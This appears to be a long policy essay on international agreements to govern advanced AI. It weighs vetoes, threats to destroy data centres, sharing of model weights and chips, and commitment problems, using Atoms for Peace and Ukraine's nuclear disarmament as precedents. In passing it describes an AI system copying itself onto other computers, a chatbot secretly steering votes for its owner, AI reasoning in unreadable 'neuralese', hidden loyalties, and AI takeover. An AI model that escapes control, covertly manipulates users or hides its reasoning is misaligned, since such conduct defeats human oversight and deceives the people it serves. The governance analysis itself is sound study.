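The critic pressed that point in a rejoinder, arguing that a state might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for example, China could gain relative to America by destroying both countries' chips. Grieco's formula for relative gains illustrates this. Suppose that China loses 10 and the United States loses 30 when all the compute is destroyed, and that China gives the gap a weight of 1.2. China then values the outcome at −10 + 1.2 × 20 = 14, so it gains from an act that makes both countries poorer. The same is true for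 any weight above 0.5.

The warning signs are also less clear than in the nuclear standoff. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it, but the warning of an AI takeover might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Friedman adds that exposed data centres could tempt a government to attack first or seize them, or could be destroyed in a false alarm. A nuclear-armed submarine can survive a first strike and retaliate later, but a government that expects to lose access to the other side's data centres has to act at once. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when both would have to consent to hosting targets.

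### Signs of a badly designed veto

A veto is dangerous if deadlock leads to a result that nobody wants. For example, if chips lock after three months unless renewed, a disagreement between two governments about one experiment could shut down hospitals. Keeping the old rules by default avoids this, but may leave a new danger uncontrolled. If every bloc can veto new training runs, the most cautious bloc sets the limit, but if every bloc can veto new safety rules, the bloc most willing to take risks sets it. An agreement could therefore require unanimous consent to raise the ceiling on AI capability, but let a smaller number of blocs pause a suspicious project for a few weeks.

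A state with a veto can demand unrelated concessions in return for a signature that does it no harm to give. It might refuse to approve a routine security update, for instance, until the leader lifts a tariff. Aarne and Petrie do want lagging states to use their leverage to obtain technology or a slower pace, so the agreement should say which demands are legitimate. It should also require a written safety reason for each refusal and let the other parties renew routine updates without the objector. Designers should be wary of any veto that covers everything the chips do, because the more hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the chips, the more a state can demand for its signature.

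A veto can be too harmful to its holder to use. If stopping all the leader's chips would harm the trailing state by 20, because the leader would stop the trailing state's chips in return, the trailing state would not do it over a violation that harms it by 5. The leader could then commit one such violation after another without provoking a response. If the trailing state could instead block a single training run at a harm to itself of 2, the leader would have to take the threat seriously. In the 2031 dispute, a better agreement might have stopped only the disputed research, given a joint panel 60 days to test it, and reserved the destruction of data centres for a country that carried on regardless.

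## What shared control does to safety and the spread of dangerous AI

A trailing state doesn't need a copy of a dangerous AI model to vote on whether to release it. Votes, model weights, chips and published research carry different risks when shared, so a leader that refuses to share one on safety grounds may still be able to offer another.

### How sharing could do harm

Every extra copy of a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. If each of five independent sites had a 10% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose them is 41%. Sharing adds less risk if the leader's own security is already poor. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo reports that security experts at major AI laboratories assume the Chinese government has probably already penetrated the laboratories and could take what it wanted. If one site has an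 80% risk of theft, a second with the same risk raises the total to 96%. Sharing votes does not add this risk unless the weights are also handed over or stored in several countries.

After an agreement ends, a leader can stop shipping chips but can't take back a training method that others have learned. Most of this risk comes from joint research teams and published algorithms. Inspectors and board members also learn something, but they learn much less from a summary of safety tests than they would from the training code.

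Sharing weights, chips or research also increases the number of projects that could race if the agreement collapsed. Sharing only votes on a board does not, because a state that loses its seat has no more chips than before.

Votes and vetoes can slow down decisions in an emergency, while a leader that offers only money or an online service can act without waiting for anyone. If an AI system starts copying itself onto other companies' computers, and the members need three days to reach the majority required to stop it, the system has three days to spread. Letting any member stop the system at once, and requiring a majority only to restart it, avoids this delay.

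Finally, a reward for closing an AI programme can lead countries to start one. If a basic programme costs $10 billion and the leader pays $30 billion to any country that closes its own, a country could make $20 billion by building a programme and then closing it. This risk is most obvious with payouts, but reserving board seats for countries with advanced laboratories would have a similar effect.

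### Atoms for Peace

The closest historical test of these worries is Atoms for Peace, an American programme to share civilian nuclear technology. Since 1946 the United States had kept most of its nuclear knowledge secret, but by 1953 both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs. That December, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for peaceful use.

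Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow this kind of cooperation. The United States then declassified a great deal of research, trained foreign scientists, and supplied dozens of countries with research reactors and enriched uranium to run them. Recipients promised to use the help only for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, was supposed to promote nuclear power and check that countries did not divert material to weapons. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa received American reactors and later built nuclear weapons, although they relied mainly on other suppliers or their own work to build them.

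India's bomb was more directly connected to peaceful aid. In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied about 20 tonnes of the heavy water it needed. India promised to use them peacefully, but the agreements did not provide for international inspections. The reactor started up in 1960. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel in a plant that drew on American methods, and used that plutonium in its first nuclear test on 18 May 1974. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise.

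Canada then cut off nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor running until 2010. Supplier countries began to coordinate stricter export rules, but the rules came too late to affect what India already had. A leader in AI would face the same problem after handing over model weights.

The case is stronger evidence against sharing without conditions than against sharing in general. Inspections and an explicit ban on explosives would have made it much harder for India to use the plutonium openly. India also had its own reasons to want a bomb, particularly after China tested one in 1964, and its atomic energy programme predated the Canadian offer. India might still have built a bomb without CIRUS, but probably later.

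### Does peaceful nuclear aid spread weapons?

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann investigated whether India was typical. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. After accounting statistically for other influences, such as military threats, he found that countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced threats to their security. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists, increased the risk.

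Other researchers dispute how much civilian aid matters. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb*, published the same year, traced the spread of nuclear weapons to "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with bomb designs, weapons-grade material or the plants that produce it. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that between 1954 and 2000, countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller agrees that these programmes give countries useful skills, but argues that they also attract attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect, and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

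These results conflict less than they seem, because Fuhrmann counted aid agreements while Miller looked at energy programmes. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. Aid could therefore go to future weapons states without making them want weapons. With only nine nuclear-armed states, a few cases can also change the statistics a lot.

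Model weights and advanced training methods resemble Kroenig's sensitive assistance, since they let the recipient build dangerous systems directly. Monitored access to a model is closer to a power station that depends on foreign fuel. The recipient gains experience and can train a weaker model on the model's answers, but it can't extract the weights from an online service the way India extracted plutonium from used fuel. It would also lose the service if it broke the agreement, and Miller thinks this kind of pressure has restrained countries with nuclear energy.

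### Why a pause could lead to a faster race

If a deal to share chips and research collapses, it could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed it. In a July 2026 Forethought post, Tom Davidson called Plan A's growing stockpile of compute "dry tinder" and calculated that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, recorded that August, Kokotajlo guessed about three times faster. The table applies both figures to an intelligence explosion that would otherwise last a year.

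| When the deal collapses | Growth in compute | Duration if tenfold compute means five times the speed | Duration if it means three times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

In all four cases, a joint panel that took 60 days to judge a suspicious project would finish too late. A commenter on a forum copy of the Forethought post objected that compute cannot speed up everything. Researchers have to wait a week for the result of a week-long experiment, however many chips they have. If such waiting makes up a tenth of the original year, the intelligence explosion would last at least five weeks, which is still very fast but leaves governments some time to respond.

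Banned algorithms would add to the danger, because companies would have published them and a country that broke the deal could start using them all at once. Over time, more companies and countries would have the chips and knowledge to do this. Each might fear that another was about to start, and go first.

Davidson's argument matters most to people who are fairly optimistic about AI without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse, but someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% would have much more to lose from a failed deal.

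### Would governments destroy the data centres?

Plan A is meant to remove this danger by letting each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal fails. According to Forethought's post, this probably would not happen quickly enough. If a violation took days to detect, the cheating country could copy its weights and methods to a safe place before the data centres were destroyed. It could also secretly disable the off-switches in its chips or send troops to defend the data centres.

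A third AI power would complicate enforcement. If Europe caught up, it might have to put some data centres where the United States could destroy them and others where China could. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones that American forces couldn't reach.

Davidson worries most that governments would choose not to punish violations. The United States does not attack Russia with nuclear weapons because Russia would retaliate. In Plan A, China would similarly be discouraged from punishing an American violation, because the United States would destroy China's data centres in return. China would also need to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could rebuild quickly. By then, robots might do most of the physical work in both economies. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington over export controls on its chips, and expects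 the pressure against destroying most of an economy to be far greater.

He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could be allowed to destroy data centres without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck two economies before anyone could stop it.

Kokotajlo replied to this criticism in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He wants the destruction to be very costly so that nobody threatens it over a tariff. He accepts that governments might not go through with it, for instance if a new US president trusted recent safety research and let American companies start an intelligence explosion. But he argues that other countries would destroy the data centres if they were frightened enough, and that if they held back, it would be because several years of examining the evidence had led them to think things would probably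 turn out well. He considers this a great improvement on the present race.

This reply depends on governments judging the danger correctly. Kokotajlo calls mistakes by regulators his team's "number one concern", and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A.

### Limiting chips instead of software

Davidson's alternative is to stop building new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, the racers would have to build more data centres before they could go much faster. Governments could also change their minds more easily, because they could allow more chips later if software progress looked too risky, whereas countries that had already built huge data centres would be very reluctant to destroy them.

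Davidson acknowledges two drawbacks of the alternative. Software is easier to steal than a data centre, so new methods would probably leak to secret projects. More efficient AI systems might also reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people cannot read, while larger, less efficient systems could keep reasoning in ordinary text.

80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative plan" and would be very happy with it. He still prefers to add chips because governments can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra compute could also make safer training methods practical. If one needed ten times as much compute, a world that was still building data centres might have enough within a year or two. The AI Futures Project's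 *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts Davidson's criticism as constructive.

The choice between the two plans depends on whether the deal is likely to last. If it lasts, more compute gives researchers more ways to make AI safe, but if it collapses, the same compute speeds up the race. So a government that doubts its successors will keep the deal has good reason to limit chips first.

### How the deal could strengthen China

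Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up. China would get American algorithms and a much larger share of the world's compute. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would enter the new race in a stronger position than it is in today.

| Share of the world's compute in 2040 | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the data centres survive | 35% | 20% | 45% |
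| If only protected reserves survive | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The reserves are chips that each country keeps out of the other's reach, and they match the shares countries held before the deal. Destroying the data centres would raise the American advantage over China from less than 2:1 to 10:1. China would therefore have less reason than the United States to carry out the threat to destroy them, even though the threat is meant to protect China.

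China would keep the algorithms in either case, and probably also advanced chip technology. Davidson thinks China's industrial strength could then make it dominant, and that a Chinese decisive strategic advantage would probably lead to a single global dictator. He does not consider this enough reason to reject Plan A, because he expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination. But he would like a version that did more to preserve the present balance of power.

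Beijing would probably see that as containment, as Friedman argued it would see any deal that kept a decisive American lead. Kokotajlo sees wider access to advanced AI as one of the plan's purposes. He told Lawfare that power is otherwise about to concentrate immensely in the United States, and that a few Chinese companies trailing behind would be "cold comfort" to a country like India.

### The danger of a single owner

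A leader that shares nothing avoids many of these risks, but everyone else has to trust it. Kokotajlo argues that even several competing companies are "a monopoly waiting to happen" if they are all in one country, because its government could nationalise them. In the earlier interview about *AI 2027*, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its best one to three AIs. About ten distinct minds would then decide almost everything, and whoever shaped their values would have enormous power.

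That power could threaten the leading country's own citizens. A president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, because threatening to bomb American cities wouldn't help win an election. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote Kokotajlo's view that superintelligence would be effective at everything, including domestic political struggles. People who fear this have a reason to support shared control even if they don't care about compensating a foreign rival.

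Abuse could begin long before superintelligence. Kokotajlo gives the example of a chatbot, used by 100 million Americans, that secretly promotes its owner's favourite candidate. If it changed how 1% of them voted, that would be a million votes. Courts and legislatures could do little about such influence if they didn't know how the company had trained or instructed the chatbot.

80,000 Hours interviewer Luisa Rodriguez suggested that Plan A might make abuse easier because it would let two governments decide which algorithms are safe. Kokotajlo disagreed. He argued that without an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead would not be enough for a president or chief executive to take over, and that open research would make secret instructions much harder to hide. His answer is persuasive while the deal lasts, but if the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, a lead of six months,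 or even six weeks, could again be decisive.

### More overseers or more owners?

Outside overseers may catch mistakes that the leader misses. Suppose one reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw in a new model. With three such reviewers, the chance that at least one notices it would be 78% if their errors were independent, though the real improvement would be smaller because experts tend to share blind spots. Kokotajlo also compares rivals to opposing lawyers, since a company wants to persuade regulators that its model is safe, while its competitor has a reason to point out the dangers.

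Open research could make this oversight faster. A company inspected once a month is unsupervised between visits, and the inspector may mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research. Under Plan A, research data centres would publish records of their work as it happened, so outside scientists could raise the alarm immediately. The same records would also help secret projects build better AI, but Kokotajlo thinks such projects would have too little compute to keep up. He argues that anyone who believes a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the largest companies to get there within months if they race.

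Shared control lowers the risk of misuse when it adds people who can stop a dangerous action, but raises it when it adds people who can carry one out. If five countries hold copies of a dangerous model and each has a 5% chance of misusing it in a given year, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. If there is only one copy and all five countries have to approve any dangerous use, any one of them can prevent it. The safest kind of shared control therefore gives the trailing side power to inspect and stop the leader's AI but keeps the weights in as few places as possible. But this arrangement gives the trailing side less protection if the leader breaks the agreement, because the trailing side has no comparable AI of its own.

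### What a payout can buy

The recipient of a large payout could use it to fund a new race. At $30,000 a chip, $100 billion would buy about 3.3 million advanced AI chips, or about 1.7 million if half the money went on buildings and electricity. The smaller number is about 8% of the 20.2 million such chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The recipient could also employ 1,000 leading researchers at $5 million each for $5 billion a year. Limits on chip sales would reduce this danger, but the recipient might still develop better software with the chips it already had.

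Paying in instalments and inspecting the recipient's data centres would make it harder to spend the money this way, but would also leave the recipient more dependent on the leader.

The following table matches the main offers with the risks they carry and the safeguards that could reduce them.

| Offer | Main risks | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | The recipient buys chips and researchers, other countries start programmes to be paid for closing them, and the leader's power remains unchecked | Instalments, inspected data centres and an early cut-off date for eligible programmes |
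| Monitored access | The recipient trains its own model on the answers or misuses the service | Limits on use, identity checks and filters for dangerous requests |
| Model weights | Theft, misuse and loss of control over copies, none of which the leader can reverse | Share only models that have passed tests for dangerous abilities, or keep the weights in jointly guarded data centres |
| Chips | More projects can race, and an intelligence explosion could be faster | A cap on total compute, known locations and off-switches |
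| Published or joint research | Know-how outlasts the deal and helps secret projects | Share safety methods first, and delay publication of the most dangerous techniques |
| Votes | Slow decisions in an emergency, and some leakage of secrets | Let a few members order a temporary stop, and show voters test results instead of weights |
| Veto | Deadlock, or one member blocking an urgent safety fix | Limit the veto to dangerous new work, and exempt emergency repairs |
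| Power to destroy the other side's compute | False alarms, economic ruin, or a threat that nobody dares to carry out | Smaller penalties first, fast inspections and limits on how much compute each side can build |

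## Keeping the promise after the race is won

Because of the commitment problem, a trailing side could accept a generous offer, stop racing and still get nothing. The deal would benefit both sides, but the winner would later do better by breaking it, and nobody could force the winner to honor it.

### Why honest leaders have the problem too

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when a negotiated deal would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state whose rival is growing stronger may attack now because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. This can happen even if the two states understand each other's strength and intentions perfectly.

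Fearon's example is Germany in 1914. Its leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would have been pointless, because once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to give way and Russia would have been tempted to push. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

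Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a rising state can credibly promise only what it could not gain by fighting. Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefits. Fighting is therefore worth 40 a year to each, so both would prefer an equal split of 50 each.

Next year, the leader's AI will raise the leader's chance of winning to 90%. The leader could then expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 a year from a war, so it would not settle for less. It can therefore credibly promise its rival at most all 100 this year and 28 a year after that. A rival that looks more than six years ahead does better by fighting now. If AI raised the leader's chance to only 60%, the leader could credibly promise 52 a year and the deal could hold. In Powell's model, bargains fail when the balance of power shifts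 by a large amount quickly, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

### When the winner could take everything

A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could be certain of victory and lose almost nothing in achieving it. If conquest destroyed only 1% of the benefits, the winner could credibly promise at most 1 a year.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, think the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. It might quickly automate the economy, build an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. It could then give some power back, but only if it chose to. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument directly and identifies a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence.

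The states in Powell's model take as much as they can, but a real winner might keep its word because it is decent, because its voters or courts insist, or because the payment is trivial compared with its new wealth. The trailing side therefore has to judge how likely the winner is to pay.

### How much trust a deal needs

In the earlier worked example, racing is worth 0.352 to the trailing side, and stopping leaves a 95% chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose the leader promises enough compensation to make defeat worth 0.6, but defeat is worth only 0.2 if the leader breaks the promise. If *p* is the probability that the leader keeps it, the trailing side prefers the deal when:

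0.95 × [0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)] ≥ 0.352

Dividing both sides by 0.95 and simplifying gives:

0.2 + 0.4*p* ≥ 0.3705

*p* ≥ 0.1705 / 0.4 ≈ 0.43

For the offer to work, the trailing side must believe there is at least about a 43% chance that the leader will provide the promised compensation. The offer adds 0.4 to the value of defeat, slightly more than the 0.36 the leader could give if it lost one unit of value for each unit the loser gained. The offer therefore works only if the loser gains more from the compensation than the winner gives up, as might happen with money if the winner were much richer.

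The table shows how the required probability changes with the size of the promise and the value of defeat after a broken promise.

| Value of defeat if the leader pays | Broken promise leaves 0.1 | Broken promise leaves 0.2 | Broken promise leaves 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% | 85% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 57% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 43% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 28% | 14% |

The first column might describe a country that closed its laboratories and became more vulnerable than if it had raced and lost. The trailing side needs less trust to accept a larger promise, but it may also find that promise less believable. If it sees a 50% chance of receiving 0.6, it accepts, because defeat is then worth 0.4 on average. It refuses if it sees only a 25% chance of receiving 0.8, because the average falls to 0.35.

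Yearly payments require an especially reliable leader. A leader with a 5% chance of stopping each year has only about a 42% chance of paying for 17 years in a row.

### What Ukraine got for its nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, with about 1,900 strategic warheads for long-range missiles and bombers and 2,500 tactical ones for shorter-range weapons. In return for giving them up, Ukraine wanted security for its territory, payment for the enriched uranium in the warheads, and help with the cost of dismantling the missiles (Pifer, *The Trilateral Process*, 2011).

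Russia had removed the tactical warheads by May 1992, before anyone had agreed to pay for them. Ukraine then demanded compensation, and Russia agreed only in January 1994, when it still wanted the strategic warheads. Russia would write off some of the $1.5–2 billion that Ukraine owed for natural gas, a debt it had little hope of collecting. Russian President Boris Yeltsin was to put the promise in a private letter, because Moscow feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for compensation too.

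The parties exchanged the strategic warheads more carefully. Under the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), within ten months Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. Ukrainian observers would watch Russia dismantle them. Russia could not easily afford to produce the fuel before the exchange, so the United States advanced it $60 million. Washington also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling, and later in 1994 said it intended to provide another $175 million on top of $177 million already committed, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994). Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* reports that the exchange went fairly smoothly. The last warhead had left Ukraine by June 1996.

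The security promises came in December 1994 in the Budapest Memorandum, or *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). Russia, the United States and Britain promised to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
- refrain from threatening or using force against its territory or independence
- refrain from economic coercion
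- seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies
- consult if questions arose about these commitments

In the Budapest Memorandum, no country promised to defend Ukraine. Ukraine's negotiators had asked for a treaty guaranteeing its security, but American officials firmly resisted. The memorandum's English title refers to "assurances", while the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian versions use words that usually mean "guarantees". No version sets a penalty for breaking the promises, and Russia could veto any action by the UN Security Council.

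In 2013 Russia imposed trade sanctions to discourage Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union. It annexed Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, then launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and money, but the memorandum did not require them to.

| Promise | When it fell due | What Ukraine could withhold at that point |
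|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | As the warheads left | The remaining warheads |
| Relief from gas debt | After talks to settle the amount within four months | The remaining warheads |
| Money for dismantling | As the work went on | Further dismantling |
| Respect for its borders | Permanently | No warheads after June 1996 |

The exchange worked while each side still had something the other wanted. But Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to hold long after Ukraine had lost its leverage.

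### Was giving up the weapons a mistake?

Ukraine might not have been able to use the weapons as a deterrent. According to Pifer, both governments said that launching the missiles required orders from Russian headquarters as well as the Ukrainian president. Ukrainian soldiers guarded the stored warheads, but Russia had removed the firing devices. NTI's *Risky Business* reports the historian Mariana Budjeryn's view that Ukraine had neither operational control nor the nuclear fuel industry that an independent weapons programme needs.

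Keeping the arsenal would also have been expensive. Soon after independence, Ukrainian officers told officials that the warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years and that replacing the missing infrastructure would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. Ukraine had no test site and its economy was collapsing. The German Marshall Fund's *Despite the Threat it Faces, Ukraine Was Right to Give Up its Nuclear Weapons* argues that the stockpile would have been a danger to Ukraine itself.

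Others think Ukraine had more of a choice. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have gained full control of the weapons within 12 to 18 months. It also says the United States threatened Ukraine with isolation and Russia threatened to cut off its oil and gas. Those threats would have made keeping the weapons risky even if Ukraine had the technical skill to control them.

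A side with poor alternatives can reasonably accept a promise that it mostly doubts. In the worked example, a trailing side with a 10% chance of winning should accept if it sees at least a 9% chance that the leader will pay, while a side with a 50% chance of winning would need to see at least a 76% chance. Russia's invasion therefore does not prove that Ukraine should have refused the deal, though it shows that Ukraine needed better protection than the memorandum gave it.

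The loser of an AI race might be in an even weaker position than Ukraine. Russia waited almost twenty years to seize Ukrainian territory, and Ukraine could still fight back with help from other countries. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage might break its promise within months, when nobody could resist.

### Paying before victory

Paying part of the compensation in advance reduces how much the trailing side has to trust the leader. If the advance raises the value of defeat from 0.2 to 0.3, the trailing side needs to believe it has at least a 24% chance of receiving the rest. If the advance raises it to about 0.37, the trailing side needs no further promise. But the leader then has to trust the trailing side not to spend the money on racing.

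Paying early also fails if the winner can take the payment back. Fearon suggests that a rising state can instead transfer some of the sources of its power. European states once did this with territory. A state that gained land was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to start a war. In the example based on Powell's model, the leader could make a lasting deal possible by transferring enough power to cut its future chance of winning a war from 90% to 75%. It would still be stronger, and could get 60 a year from the second year onwards instead of 40 from fighting now.

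In an AI race, the leader might give the trailing side advanced chips, a copy of the model weights or better defences for its nuclear forces. The leader cannot easily take these back, but they may become obsolete. The transfer would have to keep the trailing side able to defend itself as AI improved, and a leader determined to win outright would probably refuse that.

Alternatively, the leader could deposit assets with a third party, which would pass them to the trailing side if the leader broke the agreement. This discourages cheating only while the deposit is worth more to the leader than what it would gain by cheating. A $1 trillion deposit is about 3% of a $30 trillion economy's yearly output, but only 0.03% if the economy grows a hundredfold. The third party must also be able to refuse the winner's demands. Spreading the deposit among several countries would help against political pressure,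 but not against a winner that could overpower them all.

### Small steps and inspections

The two sides can reduce the need for trust by trading in stages, as Russia and Ukraine did with fuel and warheads. For example, the trailing side could switch off a tenth of its research chips each time it received a payment, and switch them back on if the leader stopped paying.

Powell explains a result of Fearon's that supports this approach. Two states can keep making small concessions without going to war, even if each concession strengthens one of them, as long as no single step causes a sudden jump in power. Control of a mountain pass could cause such a jump. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

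An AI agreement might contain a similar jump if one training run could start an intelligence explosion. The sides could divide everything before that run into smaller steps, but the trailing side would still have to decide whether to permit the run itself. Reversing a step also takes time, and a country that had closed its laboratories might not be able to reopen them before the leader was too far ahead to catch.

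Inspections help each side detect cheating before the other pulls too far ahead. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about them because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the wider economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They think inspections have worked in the past under these conditions. Their argument is less convincing if the same chips and models are used for both the superintelligence project and civilian AI.

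Even perfect inspections cannot make a winner pay what it promised. Everyone could see in 2022 that Russian forces had crossed Ukraine's border, but that did not make Russia withdraw. Inspections are more useful for an agreement that stops anyone from gaining a decisive advantage, because the other side can still respond when it discovers a violation.

### Could AI keep the promise for the winner?

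Fearon's states cannot bind their future governments, but the leader in an AI race might be able to build its promise into the AI that its future government depends on. Both sides could agree on rules that require the AI to continue the payments and refuse to help attack the loser. If the AI ran the leader's factories, laboratories and armed forces, a president would have trouble breaking the agreement without the AI's help.

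MacAskill and Hadshar point out that any AGI project must decide what rules its AI should follow. The agreement would need to require the trailing side's consent for any change to the relevant rules, because the obvious alternative, giving the project's board the final say over changes, would make the promise only as reliable as the board.

Engineers would have to make the AI follow those rules under pressure and in situations nobody had foreseen. The trailing side would need to inspect the AI's training for hidden loyalties and confirm that the leader was using that same AI. The leader might also keep an older model without the rules and use it to train a replacement.

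Making the rules hard to change also creates a safety problem. The AI's owners need to be able to correct it if it misunderstands the agreement, but an emergency power to retrain it could let the leader remove the promise. Requiring both sides to approve a correction would protect the promise, though a disagreement could leave a dangerous fault in place. This remedy therefore depends on technical progress that the parties may not have made by the time they need to sign.

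### Is shared control more credible than money?

A veto that the trailing side holds before anyone has won can be more credible than a promise of money afterwards, because the trailing side can use the veto to enforce the agreement. If the leader needs approval for each large training run, it loses the next approval when it breaks the agreement. The trailing side can also refuse to approve a system that would make the leader unbeatable. If it can prevent anyone from becoming that powerful, it does not have to guess how a winner would behave.

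That protection could end once the trailing side approves the decisive system. If it gives that approval in return for a promise of future votes, it faces the same commitment problem as with money, because the leader could ignore the votes or remove the trailing side from the board.

The leader might also bypass the veto by using secret chips or by finding a flaw in the locks on declared ones. If the chance of this is 10% each year, the veto has only about a 43% chance of lasting eight years, no better than the barely acceptable promise of money in the worked example. A bypass may also be harder to notice than a missed payment, so the trailing side might still believe it was protected while the leader built the system it feared.

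Sharing control among several governments could make broken promises less likely. MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate this with a simple model in which each country's leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn an AGI project into an autocracy. If four such leaders all had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.16%, provided their intentions were independent. Their intentions might be independent when the threat is to one another, but not when it is to an outsider. Four allies that all feared China, for instance, might readily agree to stop paying it.
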